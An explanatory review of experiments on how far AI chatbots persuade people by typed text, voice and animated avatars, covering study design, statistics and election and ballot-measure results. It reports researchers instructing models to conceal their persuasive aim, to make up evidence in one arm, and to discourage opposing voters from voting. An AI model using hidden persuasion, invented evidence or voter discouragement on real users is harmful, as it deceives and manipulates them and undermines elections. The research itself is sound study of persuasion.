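# Persuasion by AI chatbots in text, voice and embodied form: what controlled studies have found

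## What is compared: typed chat, voice agents and embodied agents

Persuasion by AI chatbots is the use of conversational software to change what people think or do. Psychologists and political scientists have studied persuasion between humans for decades, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 they have run similar experiments with chatbots, on subjects including elections, vaccination, charity and shopping. In most of these experiments, people type and read. In a smaller number, they talk with a synthetic voice or with a figure that has a face and sometimes a body. Researchers don't yet know how much adding a voice or figure changes the result.

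### The typed chatbot

These systems use a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in reply to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it builds each reply from the patterns it learned. A chatbot is an LLM with a window to type in and software that sends the model the conversation so far with every new message.

To make a chatbot argue for a position, an experimenter writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary English that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the participant does not see. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a short base prompt with British participants. They instructed the model that its main goal was to persuade the user to support a named policy, or to support it even more if they already agreed. The model was also told to keep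 this goal to itself and to start by saying hello. The researchers then added one of eight strategies at random. Under the information strategy, the model led with new facts and cited studies. Under "deep canvassing", a technique from doorstep campaigning, it drew out the user's own views before arguing. Other strategies used stories, moral values, social norms or the rhetoric of parliamentary debate. In one version the model could choose from all of these strategies, and in another it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

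A prompt can also include facts about the person. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a study run before the 2024 US presidential election, filled in each prompt with the participant's survey answers about which candidate they leaned toward and how strongly, how likely they were to vote, and which issue they cared about. The participant's explanation of why that issue mattered was the first message, so the chatbot's opening reply addressed it. One reply, to someone who thought the Democrats were soft on open borders, began by acknowledging the concern. It then said that Kamala Harris's support for open borders was a misconception, and discussed border technology and legal routes for migrants.

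Prompts control a model's output only loosely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prompted several models to write messages near a target length. Some wrote too much and others too little, so the team reset the target every day to bring the average back. Anyone judging a study should look at the chatbot's messages as well as its prompt.

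In the 2026 experiments, the participant and the persuader strictly alternated messages, and each turn consisted of a participant's message and the persuader's reply. Conversations lasted from two to ten turns, and the participant could stop any time after the second. If either side did nothing for four minutes, the software closed the conversation. Conversations about policy took a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and the chatbot's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second.

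### Adding a voice

A voice agent puts speech at both ends of the same machinery. The usual build is a chain. Speech recognition turns what the person says into text, the LLM writes a reply to that text, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, reduces this to a sum:

voice agent = LLM agent + (speech-to-text + text-to-speech + streaming)

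With streaming, each stage starts working on partial output from the previous stage, so the tutorial's system could start speaking in less than a second.

In the audio condition of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), separate OpenAI models screened and transcribed the participant's speech, GPT-5 wrote the reply, and another model spoke it. GPT-5 was also the persuader in the typed conditions. Participants in the audio condition saw a transcript on screen during the dialogue, so they could read the arguments as well as hear them.

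A chain of this kind passes only the participant's words to the LLM, which gets the same transcript whether the person sounded bored or furious. Newer systems merge the stages. *VISAGENT* (2026) describes several, including Moshi, which can listen and speak at the same time and so does not need fixed turns. Other models take in audio directly, without a separate transcription step, but it is less clear that they make much use of tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared four such models with five chained systems and found that the direct-audio models form text-like representations of the speech internally and depend on them. A researcher who switches to a direct-audio model therefore can't assume that the agent will respond to how people sound.

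### Adding a body

An embodied agent is one the participant can see. In *To Embody or Not*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025) used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to run a plain text chat and an animated middle-aged man standing in a desert. For the animated man, one program turned the model's text into speech and another generated matching lip and face movements. Participants typed to both agents. Both prompts gave the model the same character, a man with no survival training who was fairly confident in his intuition. Participants always discussed a desert crash with the animated man and a winter crash with the text chat, so the scenario could partly explain any difference between the two agents.

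*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) went further and let people speak with the figure. Its agents, which talked about sustainable consumption, were a beluga whale, simulations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The study compared them with a typed chatbot whose character was as ordinary as the unnamed woman's, and all five drew on the same set of environmental facts. The closest test of embodiment is between the unnamed woman and the typed chatbot. With the woman, participants see a figure, hear a voice, and speak instead of typing, so the comparison can show whether these changes together work better or worse than text, but not which of them is responsible.

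Virtual reality places the figure in a simulated space around the viewer, while a robot is physically in the room. Robots have a somewhat separate literature, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, leaves them out. An agent in virtual reality can also lack a body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued aloud with a chatbot that had no visible form. The researchers did not use an avatar because a body invites social judgements that would interfere with how people judged the conversation.

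| Set-up | Participant's input | Agent's reply | Visible figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | typing | text | none |
| Moore and colleagues, audio condition | speech | speech with transcript | none |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | speech, in a headset | speech | none |
| Wang and colleagues, embodied version | typing | speech | animated man |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, embodied versions | speech | speech | animated person or whale |

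An LLM writes the words in every row. "LLM-powered" describes what produces the argument and "text-only" describes how it reaches the user, so a system can be both, though people sometimes treat the terms as opposites. A fair test of an interface keeps the model and its instructions the same and changes only the delivery.

### What counts as persuasion

Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. Noels and colleagues include behaviour as well, and require that someone intends to move the person in a specified direction. Both points matter for experiments. If a chatbot changes people's opinions but in no consistent direction, it has influenced them, but this does not count as persuasion.

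Manipulation is a narrower idea than persuasion. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but the word usually refers to influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Experiments of this type measure how far people's views moved, so a five-point shift counts the same whether the chatbot used sound evidence or invented statistics. In one arm of their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to make up evidence wherever that would persuade better than the truth. To detect manipulation, researchers have to read the transcripts, check the claims and ask what participants knew. Studies differ on whether participants knew the chatbot's goal. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) reported. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues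 had their models conceal the goal and explained it to participants afterwards.

Trust and liking are opinions about the agent, whereas persuasion is a change in opinion about the topic. Wang and colleagues measured perceived credibility by having 20 students rate each of two agents on 35 adjectives, such as "intelligent", "sincere" and "likable". The students also ranked survival items alone and then again with the agent's help. A shift toward the agent's ranking would have been evidence of persuasion, but the study did not use the rankings as an outcome, so it did not measure persuasion.

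Trust has some effect on persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party lowered their trust in AI and reduced the conversation's corrective effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, so a source can change people's minds even when they have been told to distrust it.

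Ratings of persuasiveness are also an unreliable substitute for measuring persuasion itself. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. Across three scenarios combined, the lesson made people less likely to go along with a persuasive chatbot. Yet in one scenario, a hotel recommendation, those who had taken the lesson rated the agent as more persuasive than the others did (an average of 5.23 against 4.44). The survey by Noels and colleagues separates direct outcomes from proxy indicators for this reason, but it includes studies that report only a score on a validated persuasion-related scale, so readers who use a figure from it should check which kind it is.

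### Attitudes, intentions and choices

An attitude is an evaluation of something, such as a policy. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes by asking participants to rate, on a 0–100 scale, whether they supported a policy, whether it was a bad idea (reversed for scoring), and whether it would have good consequences. An intention is what people say they will do. Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions, not actual votes, by asking participants how likely they were to vote and whom they would vote for if the election happened that day.

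An observed choice is something the researcher sees the person do. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children. A simulated choice is more concrete than an attitude but weaker evidence than a real purchase. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, for example, asked people to pick one product from each of several pairs on a simulated shopping page. Participants neither paid for nor received the products, so choosing the greener option cost them nothing.

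One conversation can affect candidate preference and intention to vote differently. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot shifted preferences mostly among participants who opposed the candidate it argued for, and raised the stated likelihood of voting mostly among those who supported that candidate.

### Why a humanlike agent might persuade more, or less

An interface might persuade through social presence, the feeling of being with another social being during an interaction, or through source credibility, the listener's judgement of whether the speaker is worth believing. It can also increase either one without changing anyone's mind. Credibility scores from different studies may not be comparable, because researchers divide credibility in different ways. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn use attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise, while Wang and colleagues use six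 dimensions that include sociability and dominance.

People spend their lives responding to voices and faces. They try to be polite, find it awkward to refuse, and take a confident manner as a sign of competence. If they carry these habits over to software with a voice and a face, a humanlike agent should persuade them more than a text chatbot that makes the same arguments.

There are also good reasons to expect a voice or a face to make an agent less persuasive. A moving face can distract people from the argument. Speech is also slower than reading. The typed chatbots in the 2026 experiments typically gave 294-word replies, which would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute, while most adults could read them in little more than one. A spoken agent therefore has to say less or keep people longer. People may also be suspicious of the agent. Figures that look almost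 human can make people uneasy, an effect called the uncanny valley, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave their characters a softened, animated look to avoid it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which users took slow replies as a sign of dishonesty, so they ran both of their agents on a single fast machine.

Earlier research does not consistently support either expectation, and both could be right. If a voice makes an agent more credible but also reduces the number of arguments it can make, the two effects could cancel out, leaving spoken and typed chat about equally persuasive.

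## Setting up a persuasion experiment and calculating its effect

Researchers test whether a voice or a face changes how well a chatbot persuades by comparing groups of people who had different conversations. The size of the effect depends on which groups they compare. Most experiments otherwise follow the same steps: choose a topic, measure opinions, randomly assign people to groups, hold the conversations and measure opinions again. A few also follow up weeks or months later.

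### The procedure

The choice of topic limits how far people's opinions can shift. Someone who already rates a policy 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points, however good the argument. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. To avoid these effects, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten policy positions with moderate public support from opinion polls for their first experiment in 2025. They also balanced left-leaning and right-leaning positions so that the result would not depend on one side's arguments.

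A presidential race is much harder to study this way. According to the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which reports election experiments by Lin and colleagues, most participants who already favoured the chatbot's candidate were at or very near the end of the scale, so the team analysed supporters and opponents separately. The team also let people discuss the issue they cared about most, expecting this to produce larger effects. It later accepted that this might have made the effects smaller, because people may already know most of the arguments about their favourite issue. Assigning issues at random would show whether it did.

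Next, the researcher measures each person's starting opinion, ideally with several questions, because an average is less noisy than a single answer. The meaning of a shift depends on how the scale is worded. Lin and colleagues used a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that a score of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring. The study's separate question about voting also included other candidates and not voting as options.

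Software then assigns each person to a group at random. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from how the researchers treated them. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers randomised. In the US election experiment, they randomised which candidate the chatbot argued for. The chatbot then encouraged that candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged opponents from voting. Because supporters and opponents received different treatments, a difference between them could come from the chatbot's instructions as well as from their politics.

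In most studies, each participant has only one kind of conversation. Some researchers instead put each participant through several conditions, which requires fewer people because each person's responses can be compared across conditions. Noels and colleagues warn that one condition can then influence responses to the next, and that participants may guess what the study is about.

Rules about conversation length affect how long participants are exposed to the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn required at least five minutes of conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two turns. If participants stay longer with an avatar than with a text chatbot, the extra time is part of the avatar's effect. A researcher who analyses only the people who stayed for ten minutes is no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups.

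After the conversation, participants answer the same questions again, usually immediately. Noels and colleagues found few studies that followed up with people later. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included a follow-up after one month, and Lin and colleagues waited 41 days on average. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn returned to their participants after about two months, but offered them another session with the same agent in the meantime, so the later scores do not show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

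To work out what share of an effect lasts, researchers should recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who completed the follow-up, so that both measurements cover the same people. They also need follow-up scores from the control group, because news and events change opinions whether or not anyone talked to a chatbot.

### What each comparison group isolates

In an invented experiment, people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 25. Every group starts at an average of 50. People who type with a persuasive chatbot finish at 59, and people who talk with an avatar run by the same model finish at 61. An active control group, which types with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, finishes at 51. The table adds three more invented groups.

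| Comparison group | Average afterwards | "Effect" of the typed conversation | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 50 | +9 | the arguments, plus spending time with a chatbot |
| Active control | 51 | +8 | the arguments and how the chatbot makes them |
| Static message | 56 | +3 | the exchange, plus any extra content |
| Human persuader, typing | 57 | +2 | who writes the messages |
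| Same agent as an avatar | 61 | −2 | the interface |

The typed conversation is the same in every row, but its effect ranges from +9 to −2 depending on the comparison group. Readers therefore can't interpret a headline that gives an effect without naming that group.

A control group that has no conversation accounts for events outside the study and for the effect of answering the same questions twice, but not for the possibility that ten minutes with friendly software might make people more agreeable in general. An active control group, which has a conversation about an unrelated topic, accounts for this. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used control chats about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners, in the same interface as the persuasive chats. An avatar study could also add a control group that talks with the avatar about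 a neutral topic, in case the avatar itself changes people's mood.

Researchers compare a conversation with a static message to show the value of being able to reply. In the 2025 experiments, the static message was 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people in a conversation could receive much more material. To isolate the effect of the exchange, researchers have to match the amount of content.

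A comparison between AI and human persuaders depends on who the humans are and what participants know about them. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues used several groups, from ordinary survey participants to professional canvassers and champion debaters, so "more persuasive than humans" could mean different things within one paper. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, which kept the label from affecting the result. They also disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not use text from a chatbot that way.

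Studies test the effect of an agent's voice and face by comparing the same agent in different interfaces. These comparisons usually vary the face, the voice and spoken input together, so they measure the combined effect.

Percentages can make a small difference look large. In the invented experiment, the avatar's effect relative to the control group is 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the typed chat's is 8. The avatar can correctly be described as either 25% or 2 points more persuasive than the typed chat.

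### Calculating the effect

The simplest estimate is one group's average later score minus another's. Most researchers improve on this with a regression that also uses the earlier score:

later score = b0 + b1 × text + b2 × avatar + b3 × earlier score + error

Here "text" is 1 for people in the typed-chat group and 0 for everyone else, and "avatar" works the same way. People in the control group have 0 for both, so b1 and b2 are each measured against that group. In the invented experiment, b1 is 8 and b2 is 10, so the avatar's advantage over text is b2 − b1, or 2 points.

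Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used a regression of this form with five conditions and added personal characteristics such as age and personality. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also had to account for repeated participation, since 6,923 people produced 18,978 conversations. Their model included the issue and how many conversations the person had already had. It also gave each participant and each persuader a separate baseline, because conversations with the same person are not independent evidence.

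Adjusting for the earlier score corrects for chance differences between the groups, such as an avatar group that happens to start a point higher. It also removes much of the noise, because most of the spread in later scores comes from disagreements that existed before anyone talked to a chatbot. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of r, adjustment leaves 1 − r² of the original variance (the square of the standard deviation).

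Some researchers subtract the earlier score from the later one and analyse the change. If the scores are equally spread both times, this leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance, where r is the correlation between the two scores. At r = 0.8, subtracting leaves 0.40 of the variance and adjusting for the earlier score leaves 0.36. At r = 0.3, subtracting leaves 1.40 and adjusting leaves 0.91. Subtracting is then worse than ignoring the earlier score, which leaves 1.

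The regression should adjust only for variables measured before the conversation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn asked people afterwards how credible the agent was, but left those ratings out of their main model. If an avatar persuades people by seeming credible, adjusting for credibility removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation:

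d = difference between groups ÷ standard deviation

The avatar's advantage over text is d = 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08, and the typed chat's advantage over the control group is d = 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. These values depend on which standard deviation a paper uses. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* divides changes in attitude by the standard deviation of the earlier scores. In the invented experiment, the standard deviation of the changes themselves would be about 15.8 points if r = 0.8, and dividing the same 2 points by that gives d = 0.13. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report their results as β, which often means a standardised coefficient, but on their shopping task a β of 0.4 means 0.4 of a product out of four.

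### How many participants the comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of detecting an effect when there is none.

The required sample follows from the uncertainty in the difference between two averages. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), and rearranging gives:

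n per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Adjusting for the earlier score multiplies this number by (1 − r²). For the invented experiment the requirements are:

| Comparison | Difference | d | People per group, no adjustment | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar and control | 10 points | 0.40 | about 100 | about 35 |
| Text and control | 8 points | 0.32 | about 150 | about 55 |
| Avatar and text | 2 points | 0.08 | about 2,450 | about 880 |

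A modest study can show that the typed chatbot persuades at all. Showing that the avatar persuades more takes 16 times as many people per group, because the difference is a quarter of the size and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Adjustment reduces the number of people needed by an amount that depends on r, which a researcher should estimate from a pilot or an earlier study with the same questions. At r = 0.5, the avatar comparison still needs about 1,840 people per group.

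With about 95 people in each group, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn calculated that they had 80% power only for effects of d = 0.41 or more, before any gain from adjustment. On the invented scale, that is about 10 points. If the avatar's true advantage were 2 points, a study of that size would have less than a 10% chance of finding a significant difference without adjustment. The observed difference would have to be at least about 7 points to reach significance, so any significant result favoring the avatar would overstate its true advantage more than threefold.

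A non-significant result does not prove that two interfaces are equally persuasive. For example, if an avatar has an observed advantage of 2 points over text with 95 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +9 points. That result is compatible with the avatar being noticeably less persuasive than text or having double its effect.

Follow-ups need even larger samples. Half of Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's participants returned, which raised the smallest detectable d to 0.58. A team that wants 880 people per group at follow-up and expects half to return has to start with 1,760 per group. If the avatar's advantage has also halved by then, the team has to start with four times as many, or 7,040 per group.

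In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, rather than calculating a sample size in advance. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. If every conversation came from a different person, groups of that size could detect a d of about 0.13 without adjustment.

### Participants who guess the purpose

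People who work out what a study is testing may give the answer they think the researcher wants. An active control, such as a chat about recycling before rating a tax policy, only partly solves this, because only the group that has just read ten minutes of arguments for the tax gets a hint about which way to move. A comparison between two persuasive agents is less prone to this problem because both groups get the same hint, unless an avatar used by one of them makes the purpose more obvious.

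People can still infer that a model is trying to persuade them when it has been instructed to hide this, as in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, then check whether the effect is concentrated among those who guessed correctly. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

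The same team argues that people who were only trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to give shifted answers months later. This is reasonable, but it applies only to the part of the effect that lasts. The part that fades could still be partly due to politeness.

### Uneven dropout

Participants who drop out after random assignment can bias the comparison between groups. For example, if people who dislike talking to a face quit the avatar condition, those who remain will like avatars more, on average, than people in the other groups. Dropout before assignment changes which people the results describe, but it does not bias the comparison.

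The number of people in each group at every stage is the first thing to look for. Lin and colleagues added flow diagrams with these numbers after a referee asked for them. Of the 2,457 people who completed the opening questions in their US experiment, 2,306 finished, and dropout didn't differ significantly between groups. Their platform saved only complete conversations, so they couldn't tell at what point people had left.

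In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5% to 5.0% of people dropped out after being matched with a partner, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between conditions. The team checked its results with Lee bounds, a method that trims the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of people. The researcher calculates the difference once with the highest scores removed and once with the lowest removed instead, which gives a range for the true difference.

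If 95% of the typed-chat group and 90% of the avatar group finish the invented experiment, the researcher would trim about 5% of the typed-chat scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the avatar's 2-point advantage becomes a range from about −0.8 to +4.8. A dropout gap of five percentage points is therefore enough to make it unclear which format was more persuasive.

Another check is to fill in the missing scores. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held.

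Voice and avatar conditions also have more equipment that can fail, such as microphones and video. Faults unrelated to this equipment can reduce the number of usable participants too. In the middle session of the study by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, a software caching problem left between 13 and 21 usable participants in each conversation group, compared with 56 in the group with no conversation. They excluded that session from their main tests.

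### Many outcomes and preregistration

A researcher who tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the chatbot has no effect. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In the common Benjamini–Hochberg method, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank to get a q-value. A small correction keeps the q-values in the same order as the p-values. In one set of nine tests, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn had a second-smallest p-value of 0.037. Multiplying it by nine and dividing by two gives a q-value of 0.167, which is no longer significant.

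How to correct for multiple tests depends on which tests belong together. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn corrected separately within each condition and type of outcome, then repeated the correction with the conditions pooled. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues corrected their tests of whether any of 14 participant characteristics changed the AI's advantage, but not their main planned comparisons, each of which they treated as a separate question. Lin and colleagues at first took a similar view in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, and told a referee that their experiments had only one or two main outcomes. The referee replied that the supplement contained more than 40 outcome models and that the team had interpreted many subgroup results as if they were planned. When the team added q-values, a comparison between people strongly for and strongly against legalising psychedelics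 was no longer significant, and the team removed the sentence that discussed it.

Both sides were partly right, because a search through subgroups needs correction for multiple tests but a single planned test does not. Correction also leaves the estimated effect unchanged, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, so it cannot fix an estimate that someone chose because it was large.

Preregistration lets readers tell the two situations apart. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the main outcome, the comparison, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. Readers can then check the paper against the plan. Some departures are harmless, and good papers report them. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues state that their 2026 follow-up was not in their plan.

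### Practice on repeated tasks

People can change their answers because they have seen the task before. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave everyone the same kind of shopping task twice in one session. The group that had no conversation between the tasks still chose more sustainable products the second time, by an average of 0.57 out of four. Some of them had probably worked out what the product pairs had in common.

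Without a control group, the researchers would have credited that gain to the chatbot. In the later session, they varied details such as the colour of the soap and the contents of the snacks, but this helps only a little, because someone who has learned to look for less packaging can apply the rule to any soap. A control group that does the task the same number of times is a better safeguard.

### Testing the avatar against text directly

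Researchers often compare each agent with the control group, find that only the avatar's effect is significant, and conclude that the avatar beats text. This does not follow. Suppose the invented experiment has 60 people per group and the researcher does not adjust for earlier scores:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar and control | 10 points | 1.1 to 18.9 | 0.03 |
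| Text and control | 8 points | −0.9 to 16.9 | 0.08 |
| Avatar and text | 2 points | −6.9 to 10.9 | 0.66 |

The avatar's effect is significant at the 5% level and the typed chat's just misses, but the data provide almost no evidence that the two effects differ. Only the test in the last row, which is a test of b2 − b1 in the regression, compares them directly.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn ran this test for each of their four avatars against the text chatbot, and also compared the avatars with one another. They preregistered the general question of whether embodied agents do better, but did not include the individual avatar–text comparisons in their list of planned models, so they report those comparisons as supplementary.

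## Measuring how far text chatbots move opinions

Most of the evidence on persuasion by text chatbots comes from experiments about politics, in which the chatbots moved opinions by about 3 to more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Much of that range comes from the choice of topic and comparison group, so any comparison with voice agents or avatars has to account for both.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

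Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They also randomised whether the conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. After writing about the issue or quality that mattered most to them, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. To produce each reply, one AI agent decided whether a web search was needed, another ran any search, and a third wrote the message.

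According to the study's supplement, the researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained the AI's persuasive instructions in a debriefing afterwards. This conflicts with Nature Asia's account, which says participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

In the election experiments, researchers compared people who had talked with chatbots supporting opposing candidates, adjusting for each person's initial opinion. There was no neutral control group. In the US, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on the scale from Harris to Trump (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7).

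Detecting an effect this small would normally require about 3,400 people per group, according to the formula from the previous section, because starting preferences had a standard deviation of about 42 points, which makes d about 0.07. But Americans' preferences hardly changed between the two surveys. The regression, which includes the starting preference, explained 94% of the variation in later scores. This adjustment reduced the requirement to roughly 210 per group, and the study had more than 1,100.

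The effects in the other two countries were over three times as large. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 federal election. Among the 766 who had the standard version, the two chatbots left people 10.0 points apart (7.5 to 12.6). In Poland, 2,118 people talked with a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki before the 2025 presidential election. Among the 523 who had the standard version, the difference was 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2). The other participants in both countries talked with chatbots that had different instructions, such as to avoid facts.

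In Canada and Poland, each chatbot accounted for about half of the gap. Canadians moved 4.6 points toward Carney after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot and 5.2 points toward Poilievre after talking with the pro-Poilievre one. Poles moved 5.2 points in each direction. If the American chatbots also had about equal effects, each shifted the average participant by only around 1.4 points.

People often compare the effects of chatbots with those of political advertising. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that the US chatbots increased support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points. But the chatbot figure is close to the difference between the two chatbots' results, whereas researchers usually compare seeing an advert with seeing none. Changes in stated vote choice are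 easier to compare with the advertising figure. After the conversation, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump one.

By that measure, the chatbots did somewhat better than a typical advert. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author on the study, called the US shift "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, however, he and his co-authors conceded that the effects, particularly in the US, were not much larger than those of advertising. They also acknowledged that people who join survey panels and agree to talk with an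 AI may be easier to persuade than people who would not.

### Why the American effects were smaller

When a referee asked about the difference between countries, the researchers offered three possible reasons. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts may have added little. The US has a two-party contest, while Canada and Poland have several serious parties. The American chatbots were also told to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, which might have clashed with trying to win them over.

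Prior exposure is the explanation with the most support. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers consistently found smaller effects among people more involved in politics. Opinions were also less fixed in Canada and Poland, where the regressions explained about 79% of the variation in later scores, compared with 94% in the US. Americans were much easier to persuade on a subject other than a presidential race, as the Massachusetts results below show.

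The party-system explanation looks weaker. Poland elects its president in two rounds, and the researchers also asked people how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The chatbots changed the share choosing Trzaskowski by 9.5 percentage points in the first round and 11.4 in the runoff, and the share choosing Nawrocki by 6.3 and 13.3. If a choice between two people made voters harder to persuade, the effects should have been smaller in the runoff. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a hypothetical runoff is not the same as a lifetime in a two-party system.

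Another difference is that all the Canadians discussed policy, while half of the Americans discussed personal qualities. Among the Americans, policy conversations were more persuasive, with a gap of about 3.8 points between the opposing chatbots, compared with 1.9 for personal qualities. Even 3.8 is far below 10, so the topic can explain only a small part of the difference in results. Model choice probably doesn't explain it either, because the Canadian experiment randomly assigned models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families, and their persuasive effects did not differ significantly.

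None of these comparisons can settle the question, because participants were not randomly assigned to countries. An experiment could test the mixed-instructions explanation fairly easily by removing the discouraging instruction for half of the participants in a single country.

### A ballot measure on psychedelics

Lin and colleagues found their largest effects in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise psychedelic substances. The researchers asked 501 people to rate their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), then used a different comparison for each of three groups:

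- The 193 people who started between 20 and 80 talked with a chatbot arguing for yes or one arguing for no. They ended up 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5).
- The 99 strong opponents, who started below 20, talked with the yes chatbot or a control chatbot. The yes chatbot moved them 14.8 points toward yes (6.0 to 23.7).
- The 209 strong supporters, who started above 80, talked with the no chatbot or a control chatbot. The no chatbot moved them 5.6 points toward no (2.3 to 8.9).

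The 22.7-point figure is again the difference between the effects of two opposing chatbots, so it does not show that people in the middle were easier to move than strong opponents. A rough estimate of one chatbot's effect is half that, about 11 points.

Strong opponents appear to have moved more than strong supporters. Limited room on the scale can't explain this, since both groups had at least 80 points to move in. But the estimate is very uncertain because there were only 99 opponents, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

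The researchers also asked about related subjects. Among people who started in the middle, the two chatbots left people 16.1 points apart on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 points apart on legalising drugs. The 2.6-point gap on cannabis was not significant. The effect faded as the questions moved away from what the conversation had covered, whereas people who only wanted to please a friendly chatbot might have shifted on all of them.

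### AI against paid and expert persuaders

These experiments do not show whether a person could persuade as well as a chatbot by text. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with UK policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, then chatted with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as an active control, ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information.

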